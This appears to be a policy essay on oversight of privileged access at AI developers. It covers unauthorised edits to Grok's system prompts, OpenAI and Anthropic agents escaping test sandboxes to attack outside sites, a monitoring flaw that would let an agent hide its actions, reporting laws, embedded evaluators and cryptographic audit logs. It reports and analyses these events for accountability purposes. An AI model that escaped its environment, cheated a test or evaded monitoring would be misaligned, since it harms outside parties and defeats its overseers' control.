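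Outside evaluators are more independent and know little about a developer's daily work, but they know which tests they have asked for. If an engineer gives "external testing" as his reason for opening a helpful-only model, the system could send the log entry to the evaluator he named, who would know if no such test existed.

Developers could extend this to most kinds of privileged access by requiring the requester to name someone outside their team in the stated reason, and sending that person the record. If an engineer copied weights "for the serving team", whoever was on call there would get a message and could query the copy within days, whereas a missed review would not appear in the specimen report for about six months. An insider could still recruit the person they name, or steal the weights through a route that requires no reason, but either would be harder than typing a plausible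 reason.

This works badly for executives, because the people they name will usually be their subordinates. Notices about executives' access should go to the board instead. Directors cannot judge whether a routine copy is normal, but they do not need much technical knowledge to ask why the chief executive used an unrestricted model alone. Such events should also be rare enough for a part-time director to read every notice. The logging system would have to send the notices without going through the chief executive's office, and someone other than the executives would have to control the list of recipients.

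## xAI's published prompts after unauthorised changes to Grok

Access notices need a particular person to notify, but an insider who alters what a chatbot tells millions of people has no single victim. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced this problem in 2025, when insiders changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. The company responded by publishing the instructions so that anyone could read them and object, rather than by counting such changes.

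### Who can edit a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation with a chatbot, usually hidden from the user. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes the typical contents, such as the chatbot's role, its values and the requests it should turn down. Grok has several prompts because it runs both as an ordinary chatbot and as an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who mention it.

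Training a model to behave differently can take weeks or months, but a new line in the prompt affects conversations as soon as it goes live. To add that line, an engineer needs only permission to change the live system. Many companies require code review, in which a colleague reads and approves each change before it takes effect.

The ability to edit the system prompt is a form of privileged access, because the prompt is also a safety control. In its risk framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, since they instruct its models to refuse harmful requests. One edit could therefore weaken a safeguard for every user without changing the model's weights.

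### Three changes between February and July 2025

In February 2025, X users found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users read the prompt, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

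At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

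In a statement late on Thursday, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

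xAI changed the published prompts again at 7:01 p.m. Eastern on Sunday 6 July, according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. It added instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge noted that xAI might have made other changes out of public view. On Tuesday Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and stopped the account from replying.

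On Saturday 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, an update to code that feeds the X account had restored outdated instructions, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025)). The company said it had run experiments and traced the posts to three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others required it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to join in when a thread was full of hatred.

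### What a quarterly count would have added

| Change | First public sign | When xAI stopped it | Count of unauthorised changes for that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Users read the new line | After users complained | 1 |
| May 2025 | Irrelevant replies on X | Within hours | 1 |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts on X | After 16 hours | 0 |

The last column is hypothetical, since xAI published no such count. A total for April to June could not have appeared before July, about seven weeks after users saw the strange replies, and it would not have shown that they concerned South Africa. The July entry is zero because xAI attributed Grok's praise of Hitler that month to a faulty update, not an unauthorised change. A reader of the totals would therefore have thought that the company had solved its problem that quarter.

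No company report alerted the public to any of the three. xAI said that it noticed the July posts that morning, but in its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), it described acting "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it to find problems quickly. The 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, so if xAI noticed before noon, Grok went on posting for at least three more hours, which is slow for a company that had promised a monitoring team eight weeks earlier.

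Users caught the May change because it was absurd. Platformer expects later interventions to be subtler, and if an edit made Grok slightly kinder to one politician, no single reply would look wrong. Publishing a count of changes that went live without approval could help, because the log behind it would include subtle edits as well as clumsy ones. If xAI reported three such changes in a quarter when the public knew of one, reporters could ask about the other two. In its May statement, xAI admits that someone got round the review once but does not mention whether anyone had done so before.

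It also helped outsiders that Grok answers in public. In its framework, xAI presents this as a form of transparency, because anyone on X can see the model's replies and comment on them. xAI concedes there that outside reports are less useful where people use a model in private, as they do with most chatbots. A user who gets one slanted answer in a private chat has nothing to compare it with.

### Was the published prompt the one in use?

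Simon Willison, a programmer who follows system prompts closely, checked the history of xAI's published files and found that they had never included the line about offending people that xAI cited in its July 2025 apology. Before the apology, he had guessed that the new "politically incorrect" lines were responsible, because those were the ones he could see. If xAI's account is correct, he had relied on the published prompt and identified the wrong cause.

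Willison found that xAI updated the files by hand, and urged it to make them update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Staff could then no longer forget to publish a prompt or choose not to. But an automatic system that covered only the prompt files would have missed the July lines, which came in through other code.

Outsiders have one independent check on the published prompts: they can ask the chatbot for its prompt. Willison did this to get the instructions behind a ChatGPT feature, and trusted the text because several approaches produced the same result. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of extracted prompts, included Grok 4.2's by April 2026. The developer does not compile these copies, so they can serve as a check on its published prompts, as the phone companies' wiretap counts did on the courts'.

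A prompt extracted from a chatbot is weaker evidence than a phone company's records. A chatbot can invent a plausible prompt, and the supposed wording of the May instruction came only from Grok, whose account Platformer warned against trusting. The published file is also a template, and some passages switch on or off depending on whether the user has search or memory enabled, so an honestly published prompt can differ from an extracted one. Proving that a published file is the one in use requires cryptographic methods, which xAI did not offer with its prompts.

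Some prompts reached the public only by accident. In August 2025 Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its characters, including one meant to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world (404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for the main chatbot and the X account in xAI's repository that November, but none for these characters.

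### Training and the missing names

Another episode, in July 2025, showed both the use and the limits of publishing prompts. Users found that Grok 4, asked about a controversial subject, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for those of its maker. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and published it, so Willison could link to the exact change. xAI wrote in a comment in the file that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder (2025) reported. The prompt could restrain the habit, but the cause was in the model, which outsiders could not inspect.

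The same doubt applies to the antisemitic posts. xAI said the cause was independent of the language model. Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, objected that a small edit to the prompt does not make other companies' models produce Nazi content, so xAI must have trained its own model with looser safeguards. Both explanations could be true, with the old lines triggering the posts and weak training failing to prevent them.

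AI Futures Project sees training as the larger gap. An impulsive chief executive will edit the prompt because it is quick, but a patient one who wants to sway public opinion could train the model to do so and publish a prompt that shows no sign of it. The group therefore wants developers to publish their model specs too, which set out the values they train for. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less do this. The group would accept redactions where the text itself is dangerous, provided the company explains each one.

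xAI also left out who was responsible. In May it gave no name and no account of how the person got round the review, and it did not reveal what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Withholding the name is defensible, since strangers would probably have harassed the person. Withholding the rank is much harder to defend. Whether the person was an engineer, an administrator of the review system or an executive determines which check failed, and the answer need not identify anyone. In February the company had volunteered the employee's previous employer, a rival, which is no help on that point.

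### The updates stop

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts. Of the eight developers in its comparison, only xAI and Anthropic published any for their leading systems. But that autumn xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the latest update. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major developer that published the prompts of its chat products. By the end of May the most recent change to xAI's repository was six months old, and SourcePulse, which tracks activity on such projects, rated it inactive in *grok-prompts*.

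In March 2026 X was again urgently investigating racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Anyone who checked the repository for a changed instruction, as reporters had in July 2025, would have found nothing from the previous three months or so.

If the repository goes a month without changes, readers cannot tell whether xAI left the prompts alone or stopped publishing them. xAI could have posted a dated confirmation every quarter that the files were current, so that readers would notice a missed one as they would a missed quarterly figure. Its December 2025 framework made no such commitment. Under public transparency, the framework lists four kinds of information that the company "may publish", including benchmark results and the share of its code that AI writes, but not prompts or the number of changes to them.

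xAI again published material after an incident in July 2026, when users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload whole folders from their computers. One user reported losing passwords and private documents that way. xAI turned the feature off, promised to delete the data and released the tool's entire code, including its system prompt. Willison could confirm from the code that the upload function now only returned an error. This disclosure was easier to use than the Grok prompts, because the tool runs on the user's machine and a cautious user can run the published version. But xAI released the code in a single batch with no history, so outsiders could not tell from it who had added the uploads or when.

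### When the owner wants the change

Musk had the most obvious interest in two of the three changes. The February line protected him from criticism, and Platformer pointed out that he often shares claims like those Grok repeated in May. There is no evidence that he ordered either change. An owner also doesn't need to bypass the normal review, because he can have the prompt changed through it, and that change will never count as unauthorised.

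The edit of 6 July fits that description better. Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media", according to PolitiFact. Two days before the edit, he announced that xAI had improved Grok. xAI put the new lines in its public files, where reporters found them before the antisemitic posts began. Publishing the prompt as promised did not stop the change, because people outside xAI could object to it but had no power to block it.

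Such an owner also controls the evidence. He can decide whether an investigation names anyone and whether the repository is updated. By May 2025 xAI owned X, so the company whose insider had changed the prompt also ran the site where users saw the results, and after the deletions outsiders had to rely on screenshots. AI Futures Project answers that regulators, investors and journalists punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, and that a protected whistleblower could expose a false prompt. This should deter an owner from publishing a fake prompt, but it does little to deter him from ceasing to publish, because silence is not a lie unless the company has a duty to speak.

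The EU's code of practice creates part of such a duty, since its signatories must include the system prompt in the model reports they send to the AI Office. A regulator with a dated copy can ask why the live version differs. But because someone can rewrite the prompt at any time, the copy would be useful only if the developer also had to send each later change.

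## OpenAI's and Anthropic's incident disclosures in 2026

AI agents caused most of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, whereas people made the unauthorised changes at xAI. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During security tests, some of them reached the internet and attacked outside organisations, apparently without any employee telling them to.

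The disclosures are relevant because the same companies would have to count their own staff's access. Employees also played a part in the events. Before the best-known incident, OpenAI's researchers had switched off filters that block dangerous cyber activity, because the filters would have spoiled the test. A published count of overrides would have included this legitimate one, but would not have shown that an attack on another company followed.

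### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had detected a serious breach, which an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis published by the Institute for Law and AI, reports that OpenAI had been measuring how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. California's attorney general says the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*,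 2026).

The first public report therefore came from the victim. OpenAI's early summary left open whether its own monitoring had noticed the attack, how quickly it had warned Hugging Face, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and even an honest developer cannot count events it doesn't monitor for.

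OpenAI then published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that two members of METR's staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days on site, and that later visits brought the total to six. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned have significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Before publication, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of their report and removed non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article that relays reporting by Reuters. The researchers said that their main conclusions survived, but readers cannot check this without the earlier draft.

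Other incidents came out piecemeal. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models acting beyond the boundaries of a test. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and said it would lean towards disclosure even when it was unsure whether an incident mattered. By then, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers had often reported breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

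OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on intervening when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's own publication had little to do with these promises. Its agents had attacked another company, which had already disclosed the attack publicly, so OpenAI would have had to respond anyway.

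### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. In September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January but which it did not discover until August. In each case the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. One model put malicious software on a public site, another attacked a real company's website, and the other two got into or attacked other outside systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner built all four tests.

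To find the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did during a task. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 per cent, for a closer look. Reading those at a minute each would take one person about 153,000 hours, or some 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic instead used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal workings. If those models share a blind spot with the models they were checking, the count will omit any incidents that fall within it.

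Anthropic's total of four depends on what counts as one incident. The model that attacked a company's website did so in four separate runs of the test, which Anthropic counted as one incident. Counting each run separately would bring the total to at least seven. As with break-glass sessions, a reader comparing developers would need to know which unit each had used.

In July Anthropic reported three incidents. There had been a fourth, but nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding it. The Next Web points out that every duty to report an incident begins when the company knows about it, and that finding out proved very expensive. Privileged access by staff should be much cheaper to count, since there are perhaps a few dozen emergency sessions a quarter. But a search can only find what someone recorded, as the FBI's filter showed.

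An outside evaluator could test such a search without reading the transcripts by writing 20 fictional incidents, mixing them in with the real records and counting how many the search caught. If it caught 18, readers would know it probably misses about one in ten incidents of that kind. It might do worse on kinds the evaluator had not thought of.

### Eighty incidents at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about how safe its tests were. According to the suit, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

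If California has described the admission correctly, OpenAI counted the incidents, but neither side has publicly explained what qualifies as one. Bonta's statement refers to "80 known incidents", while his office also uses "at least 80 cyber incidents", and these may not be the same as 80 losses of control. For example, an agent that ignored a limit inside its own test machine might count as a loss of control without being a cyber incident. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents, so the office may not know how OpenAI defined them.

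For the same reason, the figure does not show that OpenAI's agents are twenty times as troublesome as Anthropic's. OpenAI may have run more tests, searched harder or included smaller events.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. But the complaint, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop and repeated in The Vanguard USA, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

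By its own account, California therefore received little more than a total. Still, an official with legal powers learned from it that there were dozens of events to ask about. In Pozen's terms, the incidents that nobody outside had heard of were no longer deep secrets. But Bonta had already opened his investigation in September because of Hugging Face, so the total probably only strengthened his case.

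The suit also relies partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, so other developers' lawyers may advise them to disclose less.

Someone with OpenAI's full list could estimate how many incidents it omits by comparing it with a list that outsiders had compiled independently. Suppose that researchers who had never seen OpenAI's list found ten incidents. If all ten were among OpenAI's 80, the list would be nearly complete. If only five were, the list would contain about half of all incidents, and the true total would be about 160. The estimate assumes that the researchers' ten are typical, which is doubtful, because outsiders mostly find incidents that leave traces on public websites. The exercise is still realistic. According to The Next Web, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed. An auditor could compare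 a security team's list of staff misuse with employees' confidential complaints in the same way.

### What the reporting laws leave out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define the term identically. But Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach of Hugging Face.

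The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

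Each part of the fourth category is open to dispute. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they may have used every means available without trying to hide anything. They did this during a test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure their hacking skills, not to see whether they would deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena think that the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the actual damage was so far from the mass harm that the laws address. A company that decided in good faith that any one part was missing would have nothing to report.

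On the same reading, Anthropic's incidents would probably also fall outside the definition, because a model that mistakes a real network for a simulation is not deceiving its developer. Human insiders are even further outside it. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft reportable even when it harms nobody, but the present definition does not cover such theft. The engineer who copied the weights on a Sunday night would therefore create no duty to report until someone was injured.

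When an incident qualifies, the laws require little more than its date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would lower the threshold and ask for more detail. Developers would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or cyberattacks, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Because this would produce more reports, they suggest keeping most of them brief, accepting them at regular intervals unless the police need to act quickly, and letting regulators stop requiring reports on kinds of incident that have become familiar.

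Like Charnock and colleagues, they worry that a duty to report could discourage companies from examining themselves. They would set a minimum for risk assessments, and let companies remove names and combine incidents in their reports to government. A combined report would be an official version of the aggregate statistic. It would have spared OpenAI some embarrassment, but California would have learned less about Hugging Face from it than from Hugging Face itself.

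In September OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. The requirement would probably have covered the July breach. As The Next Web describes it, it would not apply to an employee who circumvented the same controls.

### The case for auditors over publicity

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot tell outsiders how far to trust the most advanced developers, which implies that better incident reports would not be enough. It proposes independent auditors with deep and secure access to confidential information. Several dozen people contributed to the paper, including staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three organisations that test AI models and later signed agreements with OpenAI.

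The events of 2026 support their argument. To judge how worrying the July breach was, a reader would need to know exactly how strong the test environment was and how the agents got out of it. OpenAI had good reason to withhold some of these details because they would also help the next attacker. Most readers could not interpret them anyway. And when a company decides what to release, outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened or left out an unfavourable finding.

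Financial auditing offers a solution. Investors rely on an audit firm to read a company's ledgers and publish a conclusion. An AI auditor would do the same for safety and security claims, and would examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how executives make safety decisions. Privileged access falls under all three. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full one.

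Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, an audit's conclusions mostly cover one system. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine more of the organisation, and at the top level they can rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. They say the most advanced developers should soon reach the second, which requires more access and a broader view of the company's risks. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally possible.

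The strongest recent evidence for audits comes from a review at OpenAI. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They had access to the code and found a flaw that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If OpenAI had published monthly totals from that system, the totals would have omitted any actions hidden by the flaw, and readers could not have known.

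But outsiders without such access made many of the discoveries of 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and independent researchers found sites that OpenAI had not mentioned. Arnold and Llerena add that some of the best questions about the breach came from academics, online sceptics and employees of rival companies, who could ask them only because the incident was public. Auditors might have found the weaknesses earlier, but they would not have replaced the people who noticed the damage.

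The top assurance level also matters most for executives. An auditor at the first level can catch an engineer's unreviewed session by reading the log, if the company provides an accurate one. If a chief executive has had the log altered, only an audit that could rule out serious deception would be enough, and nobody can yet perform one.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations it had chosen. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks on the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as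 deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

The assessors are freer to publish than earlier evaluators were, particularly to reveal that OpenAI has removed something. METR (2025) had to submit its review of an earlier set of OpenAI's experiments to the company for approval. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

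| Review | What OpenAI could control | What evaluators could say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Approval of the published text | That the agreement required approval |
| METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information in a broad public summary | Nothing about specific redactions on their own authority |
| Apollo, from November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
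| Transluce, from November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, and no publication of results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

If Apollo's public report noted that OpenAI had removed the evidence for a conclusion, and that readers should therefore trust the conclusion less, readers still could not see the evidence, but they could ask OpenAI why it was missing. In the July–August review, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a summary, and readers could not learn from the evaluators what OpenAI had struck out. They also had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had repaired the flaws affecting its live safeguards.

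Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but cannot publish results about it. This is the most serious restriction for the study of insiders, because otherwise only staff can use such a model. Transluce can give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. A small group of part-time directors will therefore have the final say on these models, though they will not depend on executives for the findings.

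Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

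An employee who knew that an executive had kept his own sessions out of the log would be unwise to use this channel, because OpenAI would learn that she wanted to talk, while the public would learn at most that the company had declined to confirm something. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Critics focus on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks arise during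 internal use, long before release. Two months later, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described "scoped rules of access".

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed believe the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. According to thezvi, the stated reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information improperly while working with outside safety researchers. The newsletter says the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, whether or not the decision was fair. Its main complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit of privileged access would have to include that check.

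OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It let these organisations in voluntarily, and thezvi calls them credible partners with valuable work to do. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other payment, and it plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Trade secrets are also a real concern, since an evaluator who has seen one company's training methods may later work at a rival.

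The agreements still seem to fall short of the second assurance level. They give deeper access than before, but each covers a narrow subject, and the rule on employees' statements makes assessors rely more on what OpenAI tells them. The assessors' independence also varies. The newsletter cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

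### Who sets the terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that demand.

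Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

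Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. In October the two companies were still deciding what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can approve what Faculty publishes, and the public would have two company-approved accounts of Anthropic instead of one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Each developer now picks its evaluators and negotiates with them separately.

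The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, has not changed this. Signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is not binding and does not specify how the assessments should work. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

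A law could settle the terms instead. Members of Congress are debating a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, but audits of models might not cover the people who have access to them. Illinois's future audits of companies' safety plans might be enough to check an access statistic if the developer had promised in its plan to publish one. But if the developer had promised only to publish a figure each quarter, an auditor could confirm that it had done so without reading the access log.

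## Cryptographic logs that outsiders can check

Checking a published count of insider access normally requires reading the records behind it, which developers will show to very few people. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A developer can publish a short code that commits the developer to the contents of its access log without revealing them, and outsiders can later use the code to detect any change to the log.

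### Eight entries and one root

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one word or a library. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the input, or to find two inputs with the same hash.

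A plain hash does not keep a short record secret. If a developer published the hash of "Break-glass session, Sunday 5 July, 23:10, A. Novak", a rival could hash every likely combination of name and time until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. The resulting hash, called a commitment, reveals nothing about the record. The developer can later open the commitment by releasing the record and the random number, which anyone can then hash together to confirm that the record is the original.

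A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one hash. Suppose a developer's log holds eight break-glass sessions, with commitments A to H, and the fifth is the Sunday night session in which an engineer copied a model's weights. The developer hashes A and B together to get AB, and makes CD, EF and GH in the same way. It then hashes AB with CD and EF with GH to get ABCD and EFGH, and hashes those two together to get the root. The developer publishes the root and the number of entries somewhere it cannot edit afterwards, such as a newspaper.

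Months later, an auditor asks to see the fifth record. The developer hands over the record, its random number, and the three hashes the auditor needs to recalculate the root.

| Step | What the auditor has | What the developer adds | What the auditor calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fifth record and its random number | – | E |
| 2 | E | F | EF |
| 3 | EF | GH | EFGH |
| 4 | EFGH | ABCD | The root |

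If the result matches the root in the newspaper, the record was in the log on the day of publication. The three hashes reveal nothing about the other seven sessions.

Suppose an administrator had meanwhile changed "copied weights" to "restarted server" in the fifth record. The auditor would get a different E, and therefore a different EF, EFGH and root. The administrator could rebuild the tree around the false record, but the new root would not match the published one. The proofs for the other seven records would fail too, because each uses E or a hash calculated from it. Deleting the record would also change the root, and would leave seven entries in the log when the developer had announced eight.

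Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The developer could also publish the full list of commitments, which would take about two kilobytes for the 63 sessions in the specimen report's second quarter. Anyone could then count the commitments and rebuild the root. The developer could still pad the list with invented sessions, though it would seldom want to inflate an embarrassing number. It has more reason to pad the number of ordinary privileged sessions, because that would make emergencies look rarer by comparison.

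Publishing roots regularly would make it much harder to backdate a review. If each review is an entry in the log, a manager who forgot one in July cannot add it to July's entries in September, because July's roots are already public. But an administrator can still remove an entry before the developer publishes the next root, so publishing a root every hour would protect the record of the Sunday copy much better than publishing one every quarter.

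### Certificate Transparency

Logs of this kind already protect much of the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that the server belongs to the bank. Organisations called certification authorities issue these certificates, and anyone who fraudulently obtains one for the bank's address can impersonate the bank. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates.

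*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system in which an authority submits each new certificate to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Anyone can download the entries. Monitors, which may be website owners or companies they hire, search the entries for certificates that the owners never requested. The logs cannot identify these certificates by themselves, because only the owners know what they requested.

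The operator of the log must also be able to prove that entries have only been added. In the example with eight sessions, suppose a reader kept the root from when the log had four entries, which is ABCD. The operator sends the reader EFGH, and the reader combines the two hashes to get the new root, which proves that the first four entries have not changed. For a log of a million entries, such a proof never needs more than 21 hashes.

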